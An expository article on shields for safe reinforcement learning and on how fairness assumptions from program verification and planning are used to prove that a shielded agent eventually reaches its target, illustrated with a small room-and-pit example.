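# Fairness assumptions in the verification of learning agents

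## Shields, targets and what safety alone does not guarantee

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a new situation and a numerical reward, and over many rounds it shifts towards the actions that earned more. This guarantees nothing about what happens during training, because an agent often learns that an action is disastrous by taking it. Formal verification is used to prove, from a mathematical model of a system, that the system's behaviour meets a written requirement. Researchers who combine the two fields use a shield, which is a filter computed from a model of the environment. It allows the agent only certain actions in each situation.

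A shield that keeps a robot from falling down the stairs does not guarantee that the robot will ever cross the hall. To prove that it eventually will, verification papers add an assumption called fairness, which means roughly that the agent does not forever neglect an action it keeps having the chance to take. This sense of the word is unrelated to discrimination or equal treatment, although *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues, 2016) does use it that way, with the hiring of job applicants as its example.

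### States, actions and chance

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a fixed probability for each outcome of each action in each state. "Markov" refers to the restriction that these probabilities depend only on the present state and the chosen action, and not on how the agent got there. (In reinforcement learning the model also carries rewards. The guarantees at issue here do not depend on them.)

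A very small MDP is enough to show most of the difficulties. An agent stands in a room, with a target it should reach and a pit it should stay out of. It has three actions, with these probabilities:

| Action | Stays in the room | Reaches the target | Falls into the pit |
|---|---|---|---|
| wait | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| go | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| jump | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The target and the pit are both final: an agent that enters either one remains there.

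A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In the general definition, a policy takes the whole history so far and returns a probability for each action, so it may be random and may have memory. "Always wait" and "wait a hundred times, then go until it works" are both policies. The definition is general enough to cover learning agents. An agent that rewrites its preferences after every step still follows one policy, because the rewriting depends only on the history and perhaps some randomness.

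A run is one infinite sequence of states and actions. Once the policy is fixed, only chance determines which run occurs, so we can ask how probable it is that the run has a given property. Under the policy that always chooses go, the probability that the agent is still in the room after n attempts is (1/2)ⁿ, which is about one in a thousand after ten attempts and tends to zero as n grows. The agent therefore reaches the target with probability one, or *almost surely*. The run in which every attempt fails is still possible in the model, but it has probability zero. Reaching the target *surely* would require that no such run exist, a stronger condition that this policy does not meet.

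### Safety, liveness and the reach-avoid specification

Verification distinguishes safety properties, which state that nothing bad ever happens, from liveness properties, which state that something good eventually happens. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines a safety property as one where every run that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. Falling into the pit is such a violation, because nothing that happens afterwards can undo it. No finite beginning can prove that a liveness property has been violated. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a delivery drone that should eventually reach its destination. Even after a year, the drone has not yet failed, since it may still arrive. Adding a deadline of 30 minutes turns the requirement into a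 safety property, because a drone that has not arrived by then has definitely failed.

Safety and liveness also require different proofs. A safety proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. "The agent is not in the pit" is an invariant of the room as long as the agent only waits and goes. A liveness proof needs a measure of remaining distance that cannot keep decreasing forever without the good thing happening, and waiting in the room does not decrease any such measure.

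Either half alone is easy to satisfy. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) describes the two trivial controllers: a robot that never moves is safe, and a robot that drives at full speed towards the goal, ignoring every obstacle, is live. The interesting requirement combines them. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, call the combination a reach-avoid specification. It names a set of target states and a set of bad states, and a policy satisfies it if

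- the probability of ever reaching a bad state is 0, and
- the probability of eventually reaching a target state is 1.

The avoid line is stricter than the reach line. A run that falls into the pit does so after finitely many steps, and any finite sequence of steps that can happen has a positive probability. So "probability 0" on the avoid side rules out every fall that the agent's choices could produce. "Probability 1" on the reach side still allows runs that never reach the target, such as the one where go fails forever, as long as their total probability is 0.

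### Computing a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield either before the agent, where it gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the agent, where it lets safe choices through and replaces unsafe ones. These arrangements are often called pre-shielding and post-shielding. Pre-shielding is simple to build with learning algorithms that already accept a list of forbidden actions, and Könighofer and colleagues note that several standard algorithms have versions that do. In both arrangements, the shield stays in place during and after training.

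Engineers compute the shield in advance from the model and the safety requirement, treating the environment as an opponent. They work backwards from the set of unsafe states, repeatedly adding every state from which, whatever the agent does, some response of the environment leads into the set. They stop when there are no more states to add. From any state outside the final set, the agent has at least one action that avoids the set however the environment responds, and the shield allows exactly the actions with that guarantee. The amount of computation grows only linearly with the size of the graph, but the graph can be enormous for realistic environments.

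Working backwards lets the shield act well before anything goes wrong. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 2 litres a second may flow in when the valve is open, possibly nothing flows out, and the valve must keep each new setting for three seconds to limit wear. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because six more litres could flow in before the valve can be closed again.

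The calculation for the room finishes immediately. The pit is unsafe, but the room is not dangerous, since waiting and going both keep the agent out of the pit. Jumping may end in the pit, so the shield blocks it. The figure of 0.1 makes no difference. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) stress in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that a classical shield blocks every action that can lead to a bad state with positive probability, however small. Other shields tolerate a small risk and would treat jumping differently, but they cannot do so when the specification demands probability 0.

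The shield allows the actions that remain. Alshiekh and colleagues require minimum interference, meaning that the shield forbids an action only if it could endanger safety. This leaves the agent free to pursue its reward in any safe way, but unfortunately it also lets the agent do nothing.

### Winning regions, stuck agents and dead ends

A shield that only avoids bad states can let the agent enter a state from which it cannot reach the target. Suppose the room had a closet whose door locked behind the agent, and the only action available inside was to wait. The closet would be safe, so a shield computed for safety alone would let the agent enter, and the agent could then no longer satisfy the reach-avoid specification.

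To exclude such places one computes a different set, the winning region: all states from which some policy satisfies the reach-avoid specification. (In a pure safety game the same phrase means the states from which the agent can stay out of trouble, which is a larger set. The closet belongs to that one.) Chatterjee and Łącki (2013), in *Faster Algorithms for Markov Decision Processes with Low Treewidth*, give a description of it that needs no probabilities at all. Draw the MDP as a graph in which some nodes belong to the agent, which picks the next edge, and the others belong to chance. The states that can reach the target almost surely form the largest set of nodes with two properties:

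- every node in the set has a path to the target that stays inside the set, and
- no edge from a chance node in the set leads out of it.

In the example of the room with a closet, the graph has an agent node for the room and a chance node for each action. The procedure first removes the pit and the closet, because neither has a path to the target. It then removes the nodes for jumping and entering the closet, because they have edges to the pit and the closet respectively. The room, the target, and the nodes for wait and go remain. The room still has a path to the target through go, and no remaining chance node has an edge to a removed node, so the procedure stops. The winning region consists of the room and the target. It would be the same if go succeeded once in a thousand attempts instead of half the time, although the agent would need many more attempts on average.

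Junges and colleagues base a shield on this kind of region and distinguish two properties it may have. They define these properties for agents that see only part of their surroundings; the versions given here are for an agent that sees its state. A region is *deadlock-free* if every state in it has at least one action whose possible outcomes all lie inside the region, so the agent always has a permitted move. A region is *productive* if every state in it has a finite path to the target that stays inside the region and uses only actions that cannot lead out of it.

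Every productive region is deadlock-free, but a deadlock-free region need not be productive. The room, the closet and the target together are deadlock-free, since the agent can wait in any of them, but they are not productive, because no path leads out of the closet. The room alone is also deadlock-free. Deadlock-freedom is enough for a pure safety requirement, as Junges and colleagues state explicitly, but the reach half of the specification requires a productive region.

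*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that starts at a fork with three branches. The first is harmless but never leads to the target, the second always leads to the target eventually, and the third carries a small risk of disaster. An agent choosing at random explores the second branch in only a third of its attempts, and the first may look attractive for a long time if the reward at the target is slow to influence the agent's choices. A reach-avoid shield blocks the first and third branches before learning begins.

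### Safe forever and still in the room

In the original room, without the closet, the best possible shield blocks jump and allows wait and go, and the region it protects is productive. We now compare two agents that use this shield.

The first policy always waits. It breaks no rule, so the shield never intervenes, but the agent gets no nearer to the target and has probability 0 of reaching it.

The second tosses a fair coin at each step and waits on heads and goes on tails. Going works half the time, so it arrives with probability 1/4 at each step, after 4 steps on average. The probability that it is still in the room after n steps is (3/4)ⁿ, about 6 percent after ten steps and less than one in a million after fifty. This probability tends to 0 as n grows, so it arrives almost surely.

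Both policies are admissible, which is Junges and colleagues' term for policies that take only actions the shield allows. They note that some admissible policies may "stay in the winning region without progressing" and thereby satisfy the avoid half of the specification while violating the reach half. The productive region guarantees that a way to the target always remains open, but not that the agent takes it. In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) find the same gap using a different formalism, a game between system and environment written in temporal logic. Their shield keeps the liveness goal achievable from every state the agent visits, but they state in a proposition that it does not enforce the goal.

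Blocking wait as well would work in this room, since only go would be left, but an agent can loiter without a wait action. If two rooms are joined by a door and each has an exit, an agent can walk back and forth between them forever. Neither walk is a mistake in itself, because each brings the agent to a room it could leave. A shield must also base its decisions on a finite history, and no finite history violates a liveness property. An agent that has waited a thousand times may still go on the next step. Könighofer and colleagues point out that any intervention on behalf of liveness may therefore be premature. Some shields do force progress, but they need a rule for when to intervene, and they restrict the agent's freedom.

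A shield that replaces unsafe actions can even cause the standstill. Suppose an agent always tries to jump, which is reasonable given a 90 percent chance of immediate success. The construction by Alshiekh and colleagues replaces the forbidden jump with an arbitrary but fixed safe action, and go and wait satisfy a safety requirement equally well. If the replacement is go, the agent reaches the target after 2 steps on average. If it is wait, the agent stays in the room forever, although it tries to leave at every step.

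In practice, the reward usually leads the agent to the target. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone with a reward for delivering a package, a penalty for collisions and a small penalty for every step. The shielded drone never violated safety and learned to deliver efficiently in a fraction of the training time that the unshielded one needed. This is good evidence that shields and learning work well together, but it is an average over five training runs, not a proof that the agent reaches the target with probability one.

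The reward can also conflict with the specification. Suppose that in the room each attempt to go loses 1 point, reaching the target earns 1 point, and waiting scores 0. An attempt then earns half a point on average but loses a whole one, so an agent that learns perfectly will learn to wait. Reward can also conflict with safety. In one experiment in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an unshielded agent crossing a slippery cliff beside lava settled at a reasonable reward but kept committing safety violations throughout training.

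Proving that the agent reaches its target therefore requires an assumption about how it chooses among its allowed actions. Junges and colleagues leave the shield unchanged and instead restrict the policy, using a notion of fairness that they adapt from a textbook on program verification.

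## Fairness in the verification of programs

Verifiers first needed fairness assumptions for concurrent programs, in which several processes run side by side on shared data. In the usual model, one process takes one step at a time, and a scheduler picks which process moves next. A proof should not depend on a particular processor or operating system, so verifiers allow the scheduler to pick in any way. A property is proved only if it holds on every run that some scheduler could produce.

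Safety properties can still be proved when the scheduler may pick any process at each step, but many liveness properties cannot. Lehmann, Pnueli and Stavi give a small example in *Impartiality, Justice and Fairness* (1981). A variable b starts out true. One process sets b to false, and the other loops, doing nothing, while b is true. On a real machine this program soon ends. In the model, the scheduler may pick the idle loop every time, and that one run refutes the claim that the program terminates. Whenever some process can run forever, a scheduler that always picks it refutes any claim that another process eventually makes progress.

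The refuting run is an artefact of the model. As Apt, Pnueli and Stavi (1984) observe, one processor may be faster than another by an arbitrarily large and varying factor, but the factor is always finite. A fairness assumption captures this without mentioning speeds, by excluding unfair infinite runs. Although concurrency motivated the work, Francez (1986) notes in *Fair Termination of Concurrent Processes* that researchers stated most early results for single programs with free choices, because their notation is more elegant. That made it easy to apply the idea to a single agent choosing among its actions.

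### Unconditional, weak and strong fairness

A process is *enabled* in a state if it can take a step there. A process waiting for a lock that another process holds is not enabled. Linear temporal logic is a compact notation for properties of runs. Its operator G means "at every point from now on" and F means "at some point from now on". So GF p means that p holds infinitely often, and FG p means that from some point on, p always holds.

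| Notion | What it requires of each process | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional fairness | it moves infinitely often | GF moves |
| Weak fairness | if from some point on it is always enabled, it moves infinitely often | FG enabled → GF moves |
| Strong fairness | if it is enabled infinitely often, it moves infinitely often | GF enabled → GF moves |

Lehmann and colleagues used the names impartiality, justice and fairness for unconditional, weak and strong fairness. Every strongly fair run is also weakly fair, because a process that is always enabled from some point on is enabled infinitely often.

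A variant of their semaphore program separates all three. Two processes, A and B, share a lock. A needs it only once: it takes the lock, releases it and stops. B never stops. While B does not hold the lock, it either idles for a step or takes the lock if it is free, and while B holds the lock, its only step is to release it. The liveness property to prove is that A eventually takes the lock. Three infinite runs are enough for the comparison:

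| Run | Unconditional | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| B idles forever, and A never moves | unfair | unfair | unfair |
| B takes and releases the lock forever, and A never moves | unfair | fair | unfair |
| A takes the lock, releases it and stops, and B carries on forever | unfair | fair | fair |

When B only idles, the lock stays free and A stays enabled, so even weak fairness excludes the run. When B keeps taking the lock, A is enabled after each release and disabled again one step later. Weak fairness requires a process to move only if it stays enabled, so it allows this run and A may starve. Strong fairness excludes it. If A never moved, B could not hold the lock forever, because it could always release the lock and would eventually have to. The lock would therefore be free infinitely often, so A would be enabled infinitely often and would have to move. A's first move is to take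 the lock, so the liveness property holds under strong fairness.

It also holds under unconditional fairness, but only because no run here satisfies that assumption. B never stops, so every run is infinite, but A has only two steps to take and cannot move infinitely often, as unconditional fairness requires. Every property therefore holds on all fair runs, including the property that A never takes the lock. Lehmann and colleagues introduced weak fairness after noticing this problem with processes that finish.

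Apt, Francez and Katz, in *Appraising Fairness in Languages for Distributed Programming* (1988), call a notion of fairness *feasible* if every finite beginning of a run can be continued into a fair run. Under an infeasible notion, a scheduler might reach a point from which no fair run is possible, because it cannot foresee the future. One infeasible notion requires that all choices which are possible infinitely often occur equally often. If a loop always offers one choice but offers the other only on every third round, no scheduler can make the two occur equally often. Van Glabbeek and Höfner, in *Progress, Justness and Fairness* (2018), leave unconditional fairness out of their survey because it is also infeasible.

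The definitions apply to anything that can be enabled and can happen. Van Glabbeek and Höfner compare twelve versions, which differ in whether they require fairness for processes, groups of processes, instructions, or transitions, which are particular steps from one state to another. The choice matters for a program with only one process. Suppose the program can either repeat a loop or leave it. If it loops forever, its only process moves at every step, so fairness between processes does not exclude that run. Strong fairness of transitions does, because the step out of the loop is possible infinitely often but never happens. Similarly, only fairness of the agent's individual actions can exclude the run in which it waits in the room forever.

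### Checking a property on fair runs only

A program satisfies a property under a fairness assumption if every fair run has the property. In temporal logic, one checks the formula "fair → property" instead of the property alone, where "fair" is the conjunction of all processes' fairness conditions. The guarantee holds only if the real system behaves fairly; otherwise, van Glabbeek and Höfner write, "all bets are off". The proof does establish that the design has no flaw other than its reliance on fairness.

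A feasible fairness assumption can help prove liveness properties, but it doesn't affect which safety properties a program satisfies. Any violation of a safety property occurs within finitely many steps, and by feasibility those steps are also the beginning of some fair run. So if any run violates the property, a fair run does too.

Proofs by hand needed a new method. The classical proof of termination measures the remaining distance by a rank, for instance a natural number, that falls at every step. The program with the variable b has no such rank, because the steps of the idle loop leave the state exactly as it was. For weak fairness, Lehmann and colleagues relax the requirement as follows:

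- The rank never rises.
- In every state before the end, some process is enabled whose step would lower the rank.
- As long as the rank has not fallen, that same process keeps this role.

Weak fairness then guarantees that the process eventually moves, which lowers the rank. Conversely, every program that terminates on all weakly fair runs has a suitable rank.

The example program computes the greatest common divisor of two positive whole numbers. One process subtracts the second number from the first if the first is larger, and idles if it is smaller. The other process does the reverse, and both stop when the numbers are equal. Starting from 6 and 4, the second process may idle any number of times. Eventually the first process moves and leaves 2 and 4, and later the second process leaves 2 and 2. The rank is the sum of the numbers, which goes from 10 to 6 to 4. Because the idling has no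 time limit, the proof gives no deadline for the program to stop.

### Fairness in place of probability

Suppose a program keeps resending a message and each attempt succeeds with some fixed but unknown probability p greater than 0. The run on which every attempt fails has probability zero, like the run in the room example on which go never works. Strong fairness also excludes this run, without mentioning p, because it requires that an outcome which is possible infinitely often eventually happens. A verifier can therefore delete the probabilities from the model, keep the list of possible outcomes and assume fairness.

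Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Fairness in Continuous-State Systems*, trace this use of fairness to Amir Pnueli's work on probabilistic programs in the 1980s and to a later framework by Christel Baier and Marta Kwiatkowska. These works established that the replacement is sound: if every fair run has a property, the random program has it almost surely. For a finite system the reason is short. Take a transition that has probability p whenever the system makes the corresponding choice, and suppose the system makes that choice infinitely often. The probability that the transition fails to occur the next n times is (1−p)ⁿ, which tends to zero, so the probability that it never occurs again is zero. There are finitely many transitions and countably many points at which one of them could occur for the last time, so all the unfair runs together still have probability zero.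 (On continuous state spaces the argument breaks down, because every single successor state has probability zero anyway.)

Pnueli wanted a notion of fairness as close to probability as possible, and called it extreme fairness. As van Glabbeek and Höfner describe it, extreme fairness applies strong fairness to every set of transitions definable in first-order logic, not just to single processes or transitions. The restriction to definable sets is necessary because some programs would otherwise have no fair runs. One example is a program that sets a variable to 0 or 1 at every step and also counts its steps, so it never returns to an earlier state. In any run, every step offers a transition that the run never takes, so applying strong fairness to the set of all such transitions would make the run unfair. Formulas can define only countably many sets, and a scheduler can always satisfy countably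 many by working through them in turn.

For the plain goal of reaching a target, the match between the two ideas is exact. Van Glabbeek and Höfner compare two claims about a system with one initial state and at most countably many transitions out of each state:

- The system reaches the target on every run that is strongly fair to transitions.
- The system reaches the target with probability one, whichever positive probabilities one assigns to the transitions.

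They prove that each claim implies the other. In a finite system, both hold exactly when every reachable state in the graph has a path to the target. This is close to the condition that makes a region productive.

### State-action fairness and stochastic fairness

Planning research adopted the same idea. A planner receives a model and a goal and searches for a policy that achieves the goal. Many planning models list the possible outcomes of each action without giving their probabilities. For example, a robot that tries to remove a block from a table may succeed or leave the block where it was, but if it keeps trying, it should eventually succeed. In *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains*, Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2020) distinguish two assumptions that would justify this expectation.

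*State-action fairness* is a property of a single run. Whenever the run contains action a in state s infinitely often, every possible outcome of a in s has to follow infinitely often. Writing X for "at the next point", the formula for each possible outcome s′ is

GF(s ∧ a) → GF(s ∧ a ∧ X s′).

A policy solves the planning problem under this assumption if the goal holds on every fair run that the policy can produce.

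*Stochastic fairness* treats the outcomes as random, as in an MDP, and gives each possible outcome a positive probability. A policy solves the problem if the goal holds with probability one. For these finite models, the size of the probabilities does not affect whether a policy solves the problem.

Both assumptions concern how the environment responds, and neither requires the agent to try anything. An agent that always waits satisfies both, because waiting always has the same outcome. The fairness of the agent's own choices is a separate assumption.

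For reaching a target, the two assumptions lead to the same answer. State-action-fair runs have total probability one, so a policy that reaches the target on all of them reaches it almost surely, by the same argument as for soundness. For the other direction, suppose that a policy that looks only at the current state has a fair run that misses the target. By fairness, every possible outcome in the states that this run visits infinitely often also occurs infinitely often, so every outcome leads back into the same set of states. Once inside this set, which does not contain the target, an agent that follows the policy can never leave. The run entered the set after finitely many steps, and those steps have positive probability, so the policy misses the target with positive probability.

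### A fair run with probability zero

With richer goals the two assumptions are no longer equivalent, as Aminof and colleagues show with a three-state example. The states l, m and r (left, middle and right) lie in a row, and the agent starts in l. The only action leads from l and r to m, and from m to either l or r. The goal, F(l ∧ XX l), is to be in l at some point and again exactly two steps later.

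Now consider the run

l m r m l m r m l m r m …

The agent leaves m for l infinitely often and for r infinitely often, and the other two states have only one possible outcome. The run is therefore state-action fair. But the visits to l are always four steps apart, so the agent never returns to l after two steps, and the run does not meet the goal. With only one action there is only one policy, so the problem has no solution under state-action fairness.

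The answer is the opposite if outcomes are random. Suppose the agent goes from m to l with probability 1/2. Then each time it steps from l to m, it has a 1/2 chance of going straight back and achieving the goal. The probability that it has not done so after n such chances is (1/2)ⁿ, so the goal holds almost surely.

State-action fairness depends only on how often each outcome follows m, not on what came before. In the run above, the agent always goes right if it came from the left and left if it came from the right. A random environment almost surely breaks such a pattern eventually. More generally, if a finite sequence of steps is possible infinitely often, it almost surely occurs under random choice, while state-action fairness guarantees this only for single steps.

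The same pattern also shows that the two assumptions can disagree on whether a policy reaches a target if the policy uses its memory. Aminof and colleagues overlook this and state the agreement for all policies with finite memory. Add a door in l that leads to a target, and let the agent use the door only if it was also in l two steps earlier. With random outcomes, the agent almost surely goes through the door. On the run that repeats l m r m, the environment is still state-action fair, but the agent never uses the door and so never reaches the target. This disagreement does not change which planning problems have a solution, because in a finite model, if any policy reaches the target with probability one, some policy without memory does too, and the two assumptions agree for that policy. The disagreement does matter for learning agents, because their choices depend on what they have experienced.

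### Three planning algorithms

Aminof and colleagues found that the confusion had led to errors in published work. They name algorithms by Patrizi, Lipovetzky and Geffner (2013), by De Giacomo and Rubin (2018), who are Aminof's two coauthors, and by Camacho and McIlraith (2019). These algorithms all handle a complicated goal by translating it into an automaton, a finite device that reads the run step by step and records how much of the goal the run has met so far. The algorithms then combine the automaton with the original model, so that each state of the combined model consists of a state of the environment and a state of the automaton. They look for a policy in this combined model and assume state-action fairness there.

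The combined model splits some states of the original model into several. To recognise two visits to l two steps apart, the automaton has to record whether the agent was just in l. The state m therefore becomes two states, "m coming from l" and "m coming from r", and fairness applies to each separately. A run that enters "m coming from l" infinitely often has to return to l from there infinitely often. The run l m r m never returns to l from that state, so it is unfair in the combined model although it was fair in the original one. The algorithm therefore ignores this run and reports a solution even though none exists.

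Aminof and colleagues show that a better automaton cannot repair the method, by constructing a goal, slightly more complicated than the one above, for which every correct automaton leads to the same error. The method is complete, in that it never misses a solution that exists, but it is unsound. Under stochastic fairness it is both sound and complete, because remembering the past does not make outcomes less random.

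Their own algorithm avoids the problem by keeping the original definition of fairness and turning the task into a game, which the agent wins on every run that is unfair or meets the goal. Its worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the length of the goal, and they prove that no algorithm can do fundamentally better. They conclude that stochastic fairness is the better-behaved assumption. Verification researchers had known since Pnueli's 1983 paper that simple fairness conditions do not capture randomness, and several had worked on more elaborate conditions that do, but planning researchers had missed the distinction.

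### Is it reasonable to assume fairness?

Fairness has had prominent opponents. Dijkstra (1987), in *Position Paper on "Fairness"*, considers a loop that on each round either prints 0 and continues or prints 1 and stops. If the definition of a programming language requires this choice to be fair, the implementer must ensure that the loop eventually prints 1. But an implementer who secretly always chooses 0 cannot be caught from the output, because no finite printout can show that a 1 will never appear. Dijkstra calls such an obligation void and concludes that fairness "can be ignored with impunity".

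Schneider and Lamport (1988), in *Another Position Paper on Fairness*, answered that Dijkstra's argument would also make termination a meaningless requirement, since watching a program for a finite time cannot refute termination either. Lamport also wrote a parody, *EWD 1013*, which is essentially Dijkstra's paper with "termination" in place of "fairness". This answer rebuts Dijkstra's conclusion, because the difficulty affects every liveness property and few people would give up termination. But his point about evidence still stands, since observing a scheduler, however long, cannot establish that it is fair. One has to prove fairness from the rule by which the scheduler chooses.

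Scheduling rules can guarantee strong fairness, but doing so can take a lot of memory. Van Glabbeek and Höfner describe a clerk who serves several windows of an office in rotation. Suppose a customer at the third window always arrives just after the clerk has started on the first window, and leaves just before she finishes with the second. He is waiting each time she moves from the first window to the second, but she never serves him, so the rotation is not strongly fair. Van Glabbeek and Höfner cite a result by Fischer and Paterson that a strongly fair scheduler for n windows needs at least n! memory states, while a weakly fair one needs only n. For ten windows, n! is more than 3.6 million.

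Van Glabbeek and Höfner's main objection is that fairness is often false of the system under study. In their example, Bob keeps telephoning Alice, who repeatedly either answers or does something else, such as eating an apple. Every established notion of fairness they apply to this example implies that Alice eventually answers, but she may have broken up with Bob and never wish to speak to him again. A fairness assumption amounts to the belief that whoever tries often enough will succeed. Van Glabbeek and Höfner find nothing in physics to support this belief and regard it as unwarranted by default.

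Communication protocols provide the best case for assuming fairness. The alternating bit protocol delivers messages over an unreliable channel by resending each one until an acknowledgement arrives. No protocol can get anything through a channel that loses every message. Without a fairness assumption to rule out this case, a verifier would have to reject every protocol and could not find real mistakes in a protocol's logic. The assumption is also easy to justify if the losses are random and each attempt has the same positive chance of success, because the unfair runs then have probability zero.

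For other cases, van Glabbeek and Höfner propose a weaker assumption called *justness*. It requires that once a step is possible, at least one of the components the step needs eventually takes part in some step. If Alice and Bob talk on the phone in London forever, justness still guarantees that Cateline in Paris eats her croissant, since nothing they do affects her. It does not guarantee that Alice answers Bob, because she can satisfy it by eating apples instead. Justness is a sensible default for systems with many independent parts, but it does not help with the agent in the room, which is a single component and takes part in a step every time it waits.

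Assuming fairness is thus justified for the action go, which succeeds at random half the time. The choice between go and wait is more like Alice's choice. Nothing in the environment makes it fair, so any fairness has to come from the policy.

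## What it means for an agent to be fair

Carr and colleagues define the assumption in one sentence: a policy is fair if, in every state it visits infinitely often, it takes every allowed action infinitely often. In temporal logic this becomes one formula for each state s and each action a that the shield allows there:

GF s → GF (s ∧ a)

Here s means that the agent is in state s, and a means that it takes action a next. This condition is strong fairness applied to the agent's individual choices. State-action fairness concerns the environment's response to each choice. In an MDP, random outcomes already make the environment's responses fair, so only the fairness of the agent's choices has to be assumed.

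Verifiers already had this definition for schedulers. *Positive Almost-Sure Termination* (2023), for example, applies it to programs that make random choices. Mathematically, a scheduler and a policy are the same kind of object, a rule that turns a history into a choice. But a scheduler usually stands for something the verifier knows little about, such as an operating system, and fairness limits how unhelpful its choices can be. An agent is software that engineers write and train, so they can make the assumption true by design. However, a learning agent changes its choices to get more reward, which can lead it to permanently stop taking an action, as with the agent that loses a point for every attempt to leave the room.

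### Which states, which actions and how often

The definition covers only states that the agent visits infinitely often. If the agent passes through a state ten times and ignores the same action each time, the run can still be fair. An agent that reaches the target never returns to the room, and its only action at the target is to stay there, so its run is fair whatever it did before.

The definition also covers only allowed actions. Junges and colleagues write "every action", which cannot be meant literally for an agent behind a shield, because someone who stayed in the room forever would then have to jump infinitely often, and the shield blocks jumping. Carr and colleagues add the word "allowed", which makes fairness relative to the shield, so an agent that always waited would be fair if its shield allowed only waiting.

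A fair agent must keep trying every action in each state it keeps returning to. Suppose an agent can step east or west in each of two adjacent rooms. A step towards the other room takes it there, and a step towards the outer wall tries an exit, which opens half the time. If the agent starts in the west room and alternates between east and west, it will walk back and forth forever without trying either exit. It takes both actions infinitely often, but it is unfair because it only steps east in the west room. It could be fair by keeping a separate count for each room and alternating between the two actions there. Ameloot and Van den Bussche (2015), in *On the convergence of cycle detection for navigational reinforcement learning*, use counters of this kind to show that every learning task in their model has a fair run.

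"Infinitely often" sets no minimum frequency or deadline. A fair agent may take one action a thousand times as often as another, and the gaps between its attempts at an action may grow without limit. Carr and colleagues therefore note that their guarantee of arrival sets no upper bound on the number of steps.

### Five agents in the room

In the original room, where the shield allows wait and go, one more distinction matters. *Analysis of Probabilistic Basic Parallel Processes* (2014) calls a scheduler *classically fair* if it produces only fair runs, and *probabilistically fair* if it produces a fair run with probability one. The same distinction applies to agents:

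| The agent's rule | Every run is fair | A run is fair with probability one | Probability of never leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| always wait | no | no | 1 |
| wait and go in turn | yes | yes | 0 |
| toss a fair coin at each step | no | yes | 0 |
| go at steps 1, 10, 100 and so on, otherwise wait | yes | yes | 0 |
| go a million times, then always wait | no | no | (1/2)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ |

The agent that takes turns shows that fairness does not require randomness. If it stays in the room forever, it waits infinitely often and goes infinitely often, so it has no unfair run.

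The coin-tossing agent has unfair runs, because the coin could come up heads every time and leave the agent waiting forever. Such runs have probability zero, so the agent is fair only in the probabilistic sense. Junges and colleagues must mean this sense, because their example of a fair policy randomises over all actions. This sense is also enough for the reach-avoid specification, which is unaffected by runs with total probability zero.

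In the probabilistic sense, an agent that always goes counts as fair even though it never waits. It leaves the room with probability one, and any run that leaves the room is fair. Its only unfair run is the one on which every attempt fails.

The agent that goes at steps 1, 10, 100 and so on is fair but hardly useful. It makes seven attempts in its first million steps, so there is a 1/128 probability that it is still in the room after that time. If each step takes a second, its tenth attempt comes after almost 32 years.

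The agent that goes a million times and then gives up is unfair, although it would be far better in practice. After 100 steps, the probability that it is still in the room is (1/2)¹⁰⁰, compared with 1/8 for the slow fair agent. But its probability of never leaving is (1/2)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, which is tiny but more than zero, so it doesn't meet the requirement of arriving with probability one.

Carr and colleagues call the assumptions behind their guarantee of arrival mild, and *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) uses the same word. Fairness places only a mild requirement on how often an agent tries each action, but it strictly forbids the agent from permanently abandoning an allowed action in a state it keeps returning to.

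### Why no log can establish fairness

As with schedulers, no amount of observation can establish that an agent is fair, because even after a million steps of alternating between wait and go, it may wait forever.

We cannot conclude from a log that a run is unfair either, because strong fairness is feasible, meaning that any finite run can continue as a fair one. Van Glabbeek and Höfner prove this for systems in which each state offers at most countably many options. Their construction keeps a growing list of the options that have been available so far. At each step it takes the first option on the list that the current state offers, then crosses it off. Every option that keeps becoming available is therefore eventually taken. Conversely, wherever the agent can carry on forever without some action, it can also stop taking that action at any time.

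Researchers in runtime verification, which checks running systems with monitoring software, call properties that avoid this difficulty *monitorable*. A property is monitorable if every finite log has some finite continuation that permanently settles whether the property holds. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) prove that all safety properties are monitorable, as are properties that some finite run can permanently establish. The property "p holds infinitely often" is not monitorable. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) applies the argument from the room to a closely related formula: after any log, p may hold at every later step or at none.

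In the room example, a run is certainly fair once the agent enters the target, because the agent can never visit the room again. But by then nobody needs fairness to guarantee that the agent will arrive. The fairness of that run also doesn't show that the policy is fair. The agent that gives up after a million attempts usually leaves within the first few, and its log then looks the same as that of an agent that would have kept trying.

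Restarting the agent many times and counting its choices gives better evidence, but has the same limit. If the agent chose to go on half of ten thousand visits, it probably had about an even chance of going each time. Extending this to all later visits requires assuming that the rule for choosing stays the same, but a learning agent changes its rule as it gains experience. An agent that always goes and one that stops going after a million steps behave identically for the first million steps, so no statistical test on those steps can distinguish them.

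Fairness therefore has to follow from how the agent chooses. It follows directly from the program for the agent that takes turns, and with probability one for the coin-tossing agent, by the same argument that shows random outcomes are fair. That proof still depends on the source of the randomness. Ameloot (2016), in *On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability*, suggests choosing actions with a random number generator, and adds that one must then assume the generator picks every option infinitely often. Ordinary generators are deterministic programs with finite memory, so this assumption is not guaranteed to hold, though it is usually harmless.

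### Infinite exploration in learning theory

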